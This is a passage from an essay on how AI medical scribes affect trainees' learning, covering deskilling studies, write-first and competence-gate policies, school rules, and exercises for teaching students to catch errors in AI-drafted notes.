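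The trial measured students' accuracy, confidence and speed on the cases they solved with ChatGPT. These results show how well students can diagnose with help, but not how much rheumatology they learned from ChatGPT's explanations or whether they remembered it a week later.

Few researchers in medicine have tested how people perform without AI after using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested doctors' skills after exposure to AI, the Polish colonoscopy study. The review didn't count the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it may also have missed studies of trainees.

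*Generative AI–Assisted Simulation Training Is Associated with Higher Post-Intervention Diagnostic Communication Scores* tested medical students in person after they had practiced with AI, but on communication rather than diagnosis. The students practiced telling AI-simulated patients that they had diabetes, obesity or breast cancer, with ten encounters per condition and automated feedback. Physicians scored the students' conversations with human actors before and after this practice, and the scores were higher afterwards. There was no control group, so familiarity with the exam could explain some of the improvement. The AI also gave students practice at a task, rather than doing the task for them as a scribe does.

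### Human scribes in teaching hospitals

Human scribes are a closer comparison because they also write clinical notes. They follow the physician and type during the visit, and researchers have asked whether this gives attendings more time to teach.

In *Documentation Displaces Teaching in an Academic Emergency Department*, observers timed attendings, who spent 25% of their time on teaching and 12% on documentation. Each additional minute of documentation was associated with 0.48 fewer minutes of teaching, and how busy the department was didn't explain the relationship. If documentation caused the loss, a scribe who halved it would free about 29 minutes in an eight-hour shift, and about 14 of those would go to teaching. The study was observational, so the relationship may instead reflect some attendings' preference for teaching over writing.

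At another academic emergency department, attendings reported spending 48% of their time face to face with patients after scribes arrived, up from 37%. According to *Scribe Impacts on Provider Experience, Operations, and Teaching*, 42% said they did more bedside teaching of medical students and 28% said they did more with residents. But nearly all the changes in how often they reported doing particular teaching activities were small and not statistically significant. One exception was that they were more likely to give medical students feedback. The attendings may have felt more available to trainees without changing much about how they taught.

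Ratings from an orthopedic clinic were more favorable. In *Medical Scribes in an Orthopedic Sports Medicine Clinic Improve Productivity*, surgeons rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that they had adequate time to teach. The average was 2.0 without scribes and 4.1 with them. The paper also cites a dermatology survey in which 76% of trainees and 57% of attendings thought that scribes increased attendings' direct teaching time, and 80% of trainees thought their education had improved overall.

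These results support the hope that scribes will improve teaching, but they are opinions and counts of minutes. They don't show that trainees became better at diagnosis or avoided losing skill. They would be a weak test of skill loss anyway, because the scribes were helping attendings. A student whose attending has a scribe can still practice writing her own note and may get more feedback on it, but a student who uses a scribe herself may get neither the practice nor the extra feedback.

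### How close each case comes to writing notes

The cases differ in who used the help, whether the task was perception or synthesis, and whether the help supplied an answer or did clerical work:

| Case | Who had help | Task | What the help provided | Later result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish colonoscopy | Experts | Perception | Marks on possible polyps | Lower detection, cause uncertain |
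| Norwegian colonoscopy | Experts and less experienced doctors | Perception | Marks on possible polyps | No significant change |
| GPT Base | Novices | Solving problems | Answers | Lower exam grades |
| GPT Tutor | Novices | Solving problems | Hints | No detectable difference |
| Essays on an unfamiliar topic | Novices | Synthesis | Explanations or drafts | More knowledge, similar essay quality |
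| Human scribes | Attendings | Documentation | Clerical work | Trainees' skills not tested |

A medical student who receives a drafted assessment most resembles the undergraduates with AI-drafted essays and the Turkish students with GPT Base, because she is a novice who has to combine information into a judgment, and the software may give her a conclusion. These experiments suggest that she could produce a better note without getting better at writing notes, and that she might learn less than if she had worked alone.

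A scribe may affect learning less than the chatbot did, because the student has already questioned the baker and so has done more of the work than someone who types "answer?" into a chatbot. But the Turkish students had only four sessions with the software, while a trainee could use a scribe for thousands of notes, so a small effect could build up much more.

Senior residents have more in common with the endoscopists, since both already have skills to lose. Both also have to notice what the software missed, but an endoscopist looks for something visible on the screen, while a resident has to connect facts that may be far apart in the conversation or missing from the draft. The colonoscopy studies give reason to test for deskilling in residents, but their results conflict too much to predict how large it would be.

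The human scribe is the best comparison for an ambient scribe that writes the attending's notes or formats text a trainee has written, but a poor one for an ambient scribe that drafts the trainee's assessment. The same product can do all three, sometimes for the same patient, so a hospital has to know which parts of the note the trainee still writes before it can choose the right comparison.

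## Having trainees write before they see the draft

A hospital can give trainees a scribe and still make them do some of the writing. Under one proposal, a trainee gets no scribe until she has shown that she can write a good note alone. Under another, called write-first, she writes her note or assessment before she sees the software's draft, either for every patient or only for a sample. A program can also let the scribe draft the history and leave the assessment and plan to her. No published trial appears to have compared these rules, so the case for them rests mostly on theory and on experiments with other software.

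### Cognitive forcing

Having trainees write first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they can continue a task. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry (2003) used the term for habits that doctors can teach themselves, such as naming other possible diagnoses before settling on one. With a scribe, the software or the training program's rules would require the step instead. Raka and colleagues argue that writing a note from scratch requires slow, effortful thinking, while a fluent draft encourages people to accept it quickly. If they are right, telling trainees to read drafts carefully may not be enough.

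Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with suggestions from a simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong. Some saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. The second group was less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't. Because the experiment measured immediate decisions about food, it provides some reason to think that writing first would help trainees catch a draft's mistakes, but little evidence about whether they would learn more medicine.

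### What the trainee has to write

A write-first rule can be so easy to satisfy that it has no effect. Suppose the student who saw the baker has to enter a diagnosis before she can open the draft. She types "asthma", her original guess, and the draft lists asthma too because the scribe recorded her saying it. She may then feel more certain. If she instead has to give the evidence for and against asthma and one alternative, she has a reason to search her memory and might think of Portugal. The experiments on structured reflection also favor weighing evidence over just naming diagnoses.

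*The Scribe Writes Fluent Notes. Who Writes the Doctor?* (Singh, 2026) describes a fuller routine. The resident writes a one-paragraph assessment, reads the scribe's draft, then signs a combined note that shows where the two differed and why she made each edit. The attending can then see what she thought before the draft influenced her.

Shafazand would require trainees at every stage to produce the assessment and plan before seeing any draft. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* similarly suggests that students use any medical AI only after forming an initial hypothesis. The Yale students wrote first, but that study couldn't show whether the order protected them.

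The rule would be easier to enforce if the EHR hid the draft until the trainee had saved her own text. Even then, she could type a few words to unlock it or ask a chatbot for an assessment. An attending who reads her version would probably notice if she had typed only a few words, but not if she had used a chatbot.

A program that applies the rule to a sample of patients also has to decide who picks them. Trainees may choose quick, familiar cases, which teach them least. The timing could matter too. A resident who finds out only after a visit whether she has to write the note herself has a reason to listen closely to every patient, while one who knows beforehand has less reason to do so when she won't be writing the note.

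### Leaving the assessment to the trainee

The program directors who said the assessment and plan was the most dangerous part of the note to automate would presumably welcome a scribe that left it blank. Such a scribe is technically simple to build, since the one Morse and colleagues built already omits the objective section.

*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* proposes a milder design, in which the scribe prompts physicians to confirm or refine key assessments instead of filling them in automatically. For a trainee, the wording of the prompt would matter a great deal. "What explains the wheeze?" would require her to come up with the diagnosis herself, while "Confirm asthma?" would give it to her.

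Trainees who write the assessment themselves still do the most explicit reasoning in the note, but the error in the baker's draft came earlier, when the scribe left his holiday out of the history. A student who read that history before writing her assessment would be reasoning from facts the software had selected. She could avoid this by writing the assessment from memory first, then checking her memory against the history. A senior resident who knows which details to look for needs this precaution less.

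### Waiting until the trainee is ready

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the four aims of a note, would introduce scribes only after an entrustment decision, a supervisor's judgment that a trainee can be trusted with a task. The supervisor would base the decision on observed documentation, and the trainee would have to show she could meet all four aims independently. Chen and colleagues argue that struggling to write a note is a "desirable difficulty", an effort that slows the learner down but helps her understand the material.

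Shafazand is stricter with medical students, who would write notes without AI by default. Even students who had shown competence would see AI drafts only as an exercise, to compare with their own notes. New residents would make structured side-by-side comparisons early in their first year, so they would encounter the software sooner than the program directors' panel recommended. The affiliations listed on Shafazand's article include Suki, which sells a scribe, and this makes the article's support for restrictions somewhat more notable.

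Talwalkar and colleagues note that the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) lists documenting a clinical encounter among 13 core activities that students should be able to perform when they enter residency. If every graduate met that standard, making interns wait would do little to teach basic documentation. Programs that make interns wait either doubt that graduates meet the standard or want them to practice on harder patients.

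Hanna (2026), in *Episode 64*, a newsletter for medical educators, describes a test of readiness for family medicine residents. It uses milestones from the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US residency programs. The milestones describe a resident's progress in five levels, and a resident needs Level 2 in each of these areas before using a scribe:

- clinical reasoning
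- documentation
- awareness of the health system, including AI as a source of risk
- accountability for what she signs
- awareness of her own limits

Faculty advisors tested eight first-year residents by reviewing one selected note from each, and all eight qualified after six months. Hanna based access on competence rather than year of training so that programs could explain why one resident has a scribe and another doesn't. But because everyone passed, it isn't yet clear whether the test can identify a resident who isn't ready. One note is also a small sample, since skill varies from disease to disease.

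The passing score matters as much as the test. If a program required six points on R-IDEA, nearly half of the notes that Schaye and colleagues scored would have failed, and their writers included senior residents and fellows. A much lower passing score would let most interns through within months, before they had learned most of what residency teaches. Passing shows that a resident can write about the patients she has already learned to assess. It doesn't help her learn to reason about diseases she meets later unless she also keeps writing some notes herself.

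### A call for new milestones

ACGME's existing milestones cover accurate documentation, but Rehman argued in October 2026 that residents with scribes also need to evaluate, edit and verify what the software writes. The letter proposes that residents first prove they can document, then use a scribe under supervision, and only later use one routinely. It adapts the Dreyfus model, which describes how people progress from novice to expert:

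| Stage | What the resident can do with a draft |
|---|---|
| Novice | Needs extensive supervision to verify it |
| Advanced beginner | Finds and corrects common errors |
| Competent | Verifies it independently and keeps the reasoning accurate |
| Proficient or expert | Works efficiently, recognizes subtle errors and bias, and can teach others |

Rehman suggests that programs start by piloting assessments in which residents correct AI-generated notes and justify their diagnoses and plans without help. The second task matters because a resident could become good at catching misspelled drugs and examinations that never happened without being able to explain a diagnosis, such as asthma in a baker. Rehman wants researchers to test whether the stages improve learning, and warns that the scheme will fail if attendings can't assess these skills themselves.

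### The Johns Hopkins pilot

The most detailed proposal based on residents' actual use of a scribe comes from Johns Hopkins. According to Singh, the pilot covered 48 residents and close to 1,000 notes over six months, or about three or four notes per resident each month. Residents who write several notes a day are unlikely to lose a skill, or fail to gain one, because of so few. The pilot could show what residents and faculty thought of the scribe, but residents used it too little to show what years of routine use would do.

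*Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026) draws seven recommended practices from the pilot and maps them to ACGME's competencies, the broad areas in which every resident must become proficient. It recommends, among other things, that residents master basic documentation before they use AI, that a person edit every draft, and that teachers use transcripts to give more authentic feedback. These three seem to belong, in order, under interpersonal and communication skills, where ACGME places documentation; professionalism, where it places accountability for one's work; and practice-based learning and improvement, where it places learning from feedback.

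The first practice is a competence gate. The second is weaker than write-first because the resident sees the draft before she has committed to anything. She could also comply without thinking by changing "likely" to "possibly" in every note, if the program only counts edits. Compliance would be harder to fake if she had to say what she checked. The third practice preserves no writing, but it could reveal that the student had asked the baker about time away and missed why his answer mattered.

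Singh also credits the Johns Hopkins team with the routine in which a resident writes her own paragraph first. Singh reads the Yale and Johns Hopkins studies together as showing that notes improve while reflection "gets thinner", but neither study supports this. The typical Yale student's note did not improve, and that study did not measure reflection.

### What schools and residency programs require

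Medical schools have generally restricted students' use of scribes. The University of Calgary's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Scribe Policy* (2026) bars students from using them in clinics because documentation involves "reflection, critical thinking and analysis". Students are expected to learn the technology later in training. The policy exempts students with a registered disability accommodation that requires such technology, and students whose supervising physician requires a scribe because of how the clinic works. The second exemption could become the normal case as more clinics organize their visits around the software.

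The University of British Columbia's *Use of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Clinical Documentation* (2026) prohibits students from using language models to draft or edit case notes and management plans. When the school approved the rule in January, it was still reviewing its position on scribes, which also use language models to draft notes.

A draft policy at UMass Chan Medical School would ban ambient scribes unless the course director permits them, but students could still use ordinary dictation software (Skehan, Chang and Deb, *Usage Policy for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)-Powered Tools*). This distinction is sensible because a student who dictates a note still has to compose it.

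Northwestern University's *Use of Generative AI Tools Policy* prohibits students from using AI to create patient notes, except with tools that the EHR supports. Its examples of these tools are older shortcuts that insert stock phrases, but Epic now has its own scribe, so a student could argue that the exception covers it. *School of Medicine Policy on Student Use of Generative AI in UME*, a model policy that the American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine offers its members, makes unauthorized use of AI in patient notes possible grounds for failing a clinical rotation.

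Residency programs tend to delay scribes rather than ban them. Queen's Family Medicine's *Use of AI Scribes by Resident Trainees Policy* (2026) sets out a schedule for its two-year program in Ontario:

| Months of residency | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1–12 | Residents write all notes themselves but may review AI-generated examples with a supervisor |
| 13–18 | Residents may use drafts, which they must verify and edit and a supervisor reviews |
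| 19–24 | Residents may use a scribe fully, with a supervisor's oversight |

Queen's treats the scribe as a privilege and withholds it from residents in remediation, who need extra help to meet the program's standards. That preserves note-writing practice for the residents who most need it, but it also gives them more work than their classmates when they are already struggling.

Western University's *AI Scribe Policy*, also for family medicine residents in Ontario, lets residents use a scribe from their second year if they are meeting their benchmarks and the supervising physician approves. Unlike the test that Hanna describes, the policy doesn't let a strong first-year resident qualify early.

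US teaching hospitals vary more. Central Iowa Health Corporation's *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence in GME*, approved in June 2025, lets each residency program decide whether, when and how its learners use scribes, and requires a yearly report on the effects. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center included residents in its launch for outpatient and emergency physicians but left out medical students.

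National accreditors have moved more slowly. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits US MD programs, is rethinking its standards. LCME (2025) put the impact of technology, including AI, second in its list of ten challenges. Shafazand argues that the committee needs evidence before it can set policy on scribes.

ACGME's proposed rules for all US residencies, *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), would take effect in July 2028, and ACGME invited comments on them until October 23. The proposal keeps the principle of "graded authority and responsibility", under which residents gain independence as they develop. A competence gate applies the same principle to software. The proposal also requires enough support staff to keep programs from routinely relying on residents for work that doesn't need a physician. A program could cite this requirement to justify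 automating billing text, but hardly the assessment.

### The case against shielding trainees

Today's residents will probably use scribes for most of their careers. UC Davis Health (2026) described a pilot in which emergency medicine residents use Abridge. Aman Parikh, the professor who oversees the pilot, called tools like scribes "an essential part" of becoming a confident attending. On this view, a resident who first uses a scribe after residency will make her beginner's mistakes with no attending to catch them.

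*Listening in* (Hsu, Leonard and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 surgeons who treat bone and soft tissue tumors, mostly in academic hospitals. Five volunteered the concern that scribes could interfere with residents' education, since residents currently write or dictate the notes. The response rate was 16%, so the survey is a poor guide to how common this concern is. Hsu and colleagues' discussion of it is more useful because they argue both sides.

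They write that delaying residents' use of AI could help, because a resident who relies on it early may not learn to decide which facts matter, and then won't be able to correct the software's errors. They also argue against delay, because residents already use AI and trying to stop them would be impractical. Residents kept from using it would also miss chances to learn to judge a draft. With a scribe, residents might finish their notes by the end of clinic and have time to ask the attending questions, and the attending could close the visit sooner.

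Hospitals probably cannot keep trainees away from AI in general. *The Unsupervised Curriculum* reports a survey at Griffin Hospital, a community hospital, in which 96% of internal medicine residents used AI clinically but only 18% had received structured training in it. *AI and the transformation of clinical reasoning* calls bans shortsighted, since students can open a chatbot on their phones whatever the rules are, and cites AAMC guidance that favors responsible use over restricting access. AMA's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* reports that the association has adopted a policy to expand AI training at every stage of medical education.

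A hospital can control its own scribe more easily than a chatbot, because it decides who has an account. A scribe also has to record the visit, which is harder to do secretly than typing a question afterwards. Some residents would still avoid writing their own notes, for instance by describing the patient to a chatbot and asking for one. Restricting access to the scribe would limit routine use but wouldn't guarantee that every note was the resident's own.

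The argument about preparation is strongest against a ban that lasts until graduation, which few programs propose. Queen's residents have a year to use scribes under supervision and can study AI-generated examples before that. Learning to operate a scribe probably takes much less time than learning to weigh diagnoses. Learning to judge a draft takes longer, but it depends largely on knowing what a good note about that patient would contain, and writing notes helps to teach that. Raka and colleagues would put more of the effort into teaching that judgment directly.

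The fairness objection is harder to answer. Interns have heavy workloads and little experience, and a gate on scribe use denies them relief while their seniors and attendings go home earlier. The gate might also reduce applications to a program, since Anderson and Koran-Scholl suggest that scribes could help residencies recruit, even though they too want trainees to develop independent skills first. A program could partly compensate interns by reducing their patient load or giving them software that handles only formatting and billing text. It could also have them write first for only a sample of notes, which would preserve most of the time that the scribe saves.

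### What unaided notes would cost

The Florida pilot provides a rough price. Residents spent 3.09 fewer minutes on documentation per patient with the scribe. If a resident writes some of her notes unaided and saves nothing on those, her average saving is 3.09 minutes multiplied by the share of notes for which she still uses the scribe. With one unaided note in five, that is 3.09 × 0.8, or about 2.5 minutes per patient:

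| Notes written unaided | Average saving per patient | Saving over ten patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 minutes | 31 minutes |
| One in ten | 2.8 minutes | 28 minutes |
| One in five | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Half | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| All | 0 | 0 |

So a resident who writes one note in five herself gives up a fifth of the time the scribe saves, or about six minutes in a clinic of ten patients.

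The calculation assumes that the scribe caused the whole 3.09-minute drop, which the pilot couldn't establish, and that it saves the same time on every note. If a program reserves unaided writing for complicated patients, and the scribe saves more time on their notes, residents will lose more time than calculated. An unaided note may also take longer than it did before the program had a scribe, because the resident is out of practice. The Florida residents were in their final year, so interns might save more time with a scribe, or less if they check drafts slowly.

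A resident who writes first still gets a draft of every note, but she has to write her own assessment before opening it. If that adds two minutes per note, about one minute of the time saved by the scribe remains. If it adds only 37 seconds, the average time lost is the same as from writing one note in five unaided. Nobody has timed this step, which could take much less than two minutes for a sore throat and much more for unexplained weight loss.

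Feedback may take more time than the resident loses by writing notes unaided. If an attending spends five minutes discussing each unaided note, a clinic of ten patients with two such notes requires ten minutes of the attending's time, while the resident gives up six minutes of savings. Without the discussion, the resident still practices but may repeat the same mistakes.

Nobody has established how many unaided notes are enough. One in five makes the arithmetic easy, but no evidence supports it. Shafazand would let the frequency of AI-free visits depend on seniority. The third-year resident in Ontario did something similar without a rule, writing out fewer notes as he gained experience. The right number probably also depends on the disease. A resident who sees nine clinic patients a week and writes one note in five unaided would write roughly 90 such notes a year. Those would be spread across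 all the conditions she sees, and she might never write about some conditions without the scribe.

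## Teaching trainees to check the draft

Delaying the use of scribes and making trainees write first both preserve practice in writing notes. But trainees will also have to judge drafts for most of their careers, and Raka and colleagues, at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, want medical schools to teach this as a separate skill. They think it has to be taught deliberately because fluent drafts are so easy to accept. Hospitals rely on whoever signs a draft to catch its mistakes, which works only if that person knows how to check it and takes the time to do so.

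### The four skills

Their framework, published in October 2026, divides the work into four skills:

| Skill | When to teach it | Exercise | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Introduce before clinical rotations, apply during them | Correct a draft with planted errors after a simulated visit | Share of errors found and accuracy of corrections, by type of error |
| Clinical reconciliation | Introduce during rotations, refine in residency | Correct a draft that has the facts right but the emphasis or order wrong, and explain the edits in writing | Rubric score for the explanation; agreement with a reference note |
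| Independent generation | From rotations through residency | Write a full note without AI after a standardized visit | Faculty scores on a standard rubric, tracked over time |
| Trust calibration | After rotations or early in residency | Decide whether to use, edit or override drafts from easy and difficult visits, and rate one's confidence | Agreement with experts' decisions; confidence compared with errors found |

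Error detection includes finding wrong facts, omissions, invented details and statements attributed to the wrong person. Students could start with annotated sample notes that contain one type of error, then move on to subtler errors and simulated visits.

Clinical reconciliation means judging whether the note reflects the reasoning in the visit. Suppose the draft note on the baker had mentioned his two weeks in Portugal, but only at the end of the social history, after his smoking. Every fact would be correct, but few readers would connect the holiday with his wheeze. The student would have to move the holiday next to his symptoms and explain why.

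In AI-off exercises, trainees practice writing the whole note themselves. They will need this skill when the scribe fails or a patient refuses to be recorded. Raka and colleagues also want to preserve the reasoning that goes with writing, and they would spread the exercises across training instead of putting them in a single block.

Trust calibration means relying on a draft as much as its accuracy warrants, so a trainee who rewrites good drafts trusts them too little. Scribes perform worse on some visits, such as those with several speakers or a rare condition, but which visits these are will change as the software improves. Raka and colleagues would therefore teach trainees to keep revising their trust rather than memorize a list.

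*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* offers a model for teaching a difficult case. Researchers scripted five visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes, then ran the recordings through two scribes to see which mistakes reached the notes. A student who speaks only English couldn't catch such a mistake by comparing the draft with her memory, because she heard the same wrong translation. She would have to recognize the risk during the visit and ask the interpreter to confirm important answers with the patient.

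The framework puts error detection first because comparing facts takes less clinical knowledge than judging emphasis. This makes sense for errors like a wrong date. But a missing fact is an error only if it mattered, and a student who hasn't started rotations often can't tell whether it did, so checking for omissions may belong later in the sequence.

### One session from start to finish

In a hypothetical session, a third-year student interviews a standardized patient, an actor trained to present the same case to every student. The actor plays a 58-year-old bus driver who has been tired for two months. An AI scribe records the visit. The student says she wants to check his blood count, and she doesn't examine his abdomen.

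While she takes a break, an instructor compares the draft with the recording, corrects any mistakes the software made on its own, and plants five others:

| What happened | What the draft says | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| He takes ibuprofen every day for a sore knee | Mentions the knee but not the ibuprofen | Misses it |
| He nearly fainted on the stairs this morning | Nothing | Misses it |
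| His stools have been black for two weeks | Black for two days | Corrects it |
| His brother had bowel cancer | The patient had bowel cancer | Corrects it |
| She didn't examine his abdomen | "Abdomen soft, non-tender" | Deletes it |

She has ten minutes to edit the draft and doesn't know how many errors it contains. She also changes the sore knee from right to left, although the draft was correct. The instructor counts such changes separately, because otherwise a student could get a perfect detection rate by changing everything.

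Before she sees the answers, she estimates that she found 90% of the errors. She found three of five, so her detection rate is 60% and her overconfidence is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. A month later, she repeats the exercise with a different patient:

| | First draft | Second draft | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Errors found | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 80% | 70% |
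| Her estimate | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 30 | −10 | 10 |

The combined figure of 10 points understates how far off her estimates were. The first was 30 points too high and the second was 10 too low, an average error of 20 points. Her improvement could also be luck, since a student with a 60% chance of finding each error will find at least four out of five about a third of the time. Instructors would need several drafts per student to measure either skill or overconfidence well.

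The rate also gives every error equal weight. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians scored each error in the drafts from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. If the instructor gives the two omissions 4 points each on that scale and the other errors 2 each, the student's first score drops to 6 points out of 14, or 43%.

The debrief follows the DEFT-AI questions. The instructor asks what could be making the driver tired. "He might be losing blood," the student says. The instructor asks why he might be bleeding. The student remembers the ibuprofen, which can cause stomach ulcers, and notices that it isn't in the draft. The instructor then plays the part of the recording about the driver nearly fainting on the stairs, which could mean that he has lost a lot of blood and needs urgent care. The student caught every false statement in the draft but missed both omissions,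 so they agree that next time she will write down the important facts before opening it.

Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, propose a more formal way to check AI-generated text. The learner splits it into separate claims, decides what evidence each one needs and how thoroughly to check it, examines the evidence, and records whether to use, revise or reject the claim, or refer it to a supervisor. They designed the method mainly for chatbots' answers. For a scribe's draft, most of the evidence would be the conversation. The method should help with the statement about the brother's cancer, since a learner who has checked one statement may otherwise trust the next one too. It wouldn't help with the missing ibuprofen, because it covers only claims that appear in the draft.

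Preparing a separate draft for each student would take instructors a lot of time. A school could instead show all students the same recorded visit and have them check the same draft, which would also make scores easier to compare. But students would not get to practice questioning the patient.

Instructors also have to decide what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues applied a stricter standard to the same notes, the share with errors rose from 28% to 97%. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study in which expert evaluators agreed only moderately on the type of error and its clinical risk. A student might therefore lose points for not correcting something that another instructor wouldn't have corrected either.

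### Evidence that people can learn to check

No published trial appears to have trained people to find errors in AI-written clinical text and then tested whether they found more. The closest study, *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues, 2014), predates ambient AI scribes. The researchers created two simulated intensive care charts with 14 safety problems each, such as an antibiotic dose that was wrong for the patient's kidney function. Residents and fellows had ten minutes to review a chart before presenting the case. An instructor then went over what they had missed and showed them where to find it.

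First-time participants found about 39% of the problems. Twenty-five people returned at least a week later to review the other chart, and their average score rose from about 40% to 63%. The weakest improved most, although regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. The researchers had no group that repeated the exercise without the debrief, so familiarity with the format may explain some of the gain. The two charts also shared three kinds of problem. Only 21% of first-time participants noticed the wrong antibiotic dose, compared with 48% of those who returned.

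Learning where errors tend to occur would also be useful with scribes. But the residents could search the chart for evidence, while a trainee usually has to check a scribe's draft against her memory of the conversation. *When Words Shape Care* describes a related workshop, after which first-year students were better at identifying biased language in notes. That study had no control group either, and biased wording is visible in the note, unlike a drug that was left out.

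General courses about AI may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the physicians, that advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 14.0 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

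So the course didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice. It may still have helped them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The other physicians received correct advice, so part of the 14-point gap could come from missing that advice rather than from being misled.

Simple warnings may do even less. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomized trial in which telling medical students that ChatGPT could be wrong didn't meaningfully change how they used its feedback on diagnoses. The students already gave its advice little weight, so the warning may not have been able to make them much more cautious.

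A course can also make trainees more confident without making them better at checking. *Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed internal medicine residents at the Mayo Clinic before and after a 30-minute workshop on evaluating AI answers. The share who felt confident doing so rose from 60.4% to 79.5%. The share worried about inaccurate predictions also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%, so the residents hadn't simply become more trusting. But nobody tested whether they caught more errors. Comparing each resident's confidence with their detection rate, as in the driver's session, would have shown whether the extra confidence was justified.

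Trainees may not be able to tell when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students heard a lecture on AI's limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students couldn't reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student whose list changed for the worse was right to call the chatbot influential. It would have been better to ask students whether the change was an improvement.

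Some doctors already edit AI drafts well without such training. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 eye doctors in Kyoto, 13 of them residents, wrote discharge documents for six simulated patients, with the complete patient record to check against. Experts rated edited AI drafts above both unedited drafts and documents written from scratch on most measures of quality. Even with a record to check, editing can still leave invented content. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians had three minutes to edit each AI summary of a hospital stay. Reviewers found more invented content in the edited summaries than in physician-written ones, though it was rarely severe.

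Success in a simulation may also not carry over to the clinic. A student who knows an instructor has planted errors will search for them, but at the end of a long day, a resident who has just read ten good drafts has less reason to search the eleventh. Sessions could include some drafts with no planted errors, which would also show whether trainees make needless changes.

### Whether checking teaches diagnosis

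Checking the draft depends heavily on medical knowledge. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, asked 148 final-year students in London whether GPT-3.5 had answered ten exam questions correctly. On the median question, 61% judged correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The share ranged from 47% for a case of vision loss to 83% for an abnormal heart rhythm. Students mostly said that pathology and case-based teaching had helped them judge the answers. Waldock and colleagues conclude that students who lack knowledge of a topic aren't ready to appraise AI answers about it.

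Experience seems to help as well. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* mentions an AI draft that described a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in. That is a single error, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger experiment with a similar result. Radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

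A course in checking therefore can't replace the training that gives people this knowledge, and Raka and colleagues don't claim that it can. Their framework assumes that trainees have already learned to write notes, and they want the earliest stages of training to consist mostly of writing. They don't say when trainees should start reviewing drafts or how to tell that they are ready, so programs would still need to set a competence gate of some kind. Raka and colleagues acknowledge that none of the framework's exercises, measures or stages has been validated.

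Even a student who writes well may learn little about diagnosis from finding errors. The student with the bus driver could correct all five mistakes without asking whether an ulcer or bowel cancer better explains his symptoms. Raka and colleagues present error detection as protection against never-skilling, but the skill most at risk from a scribe is diagnosis.

Clinical reconciliation comes closer, because the student has to justify what the note emphasizes, but she still starts with facts and a diagnosis that somebody else has put in order. An instructor could partly make up for this in the debrief by going through the arguments for an ulcer, for cancer and for other causes of the driver's tiredness, much like the expert analyses in the structured reflection experiments.

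Of the four exercises, writing notes with the AI off gives trainees the most direct practice in building a differential. Faculty would have to score these notes for reasoning, so R-IDEA would work better than a general documentation rubric.

To separate the two kinds of learning, researchers could randomly assign trainees to sessions on checking drafts or to the same number of hours writing notes and discussing them with a teacher. A few weeks later, both groups would look for planted errors in new drafts and diagnose new patients without AI. If the first group found more errors but diagnosed less well, programs would know that checking sessions shouldn't take time away from writing.

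### What medical schools teach now

Few schools seem to teach any of this. Raka and colleagues examined public material from the 25 US medical schools with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. As of May 2026, 13 showed interest in AI education, but only two had made AI part of the core curriculum and two more were running pilots. None of the curricula they identified explicitly covered ambient scribes. Some schools may teach the subject without mentioning it on their websites, and schools with large research budgets may not be typical.

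Finding teachers could be difficult too. Mahmud, Jadotte and Lane (2026), in *Advancing AI Competency in Graduate Medical Education*, point out that many faculty have no formal AI training. They suggest giving some faculty protected time to develop lessons and teach their colleagues.

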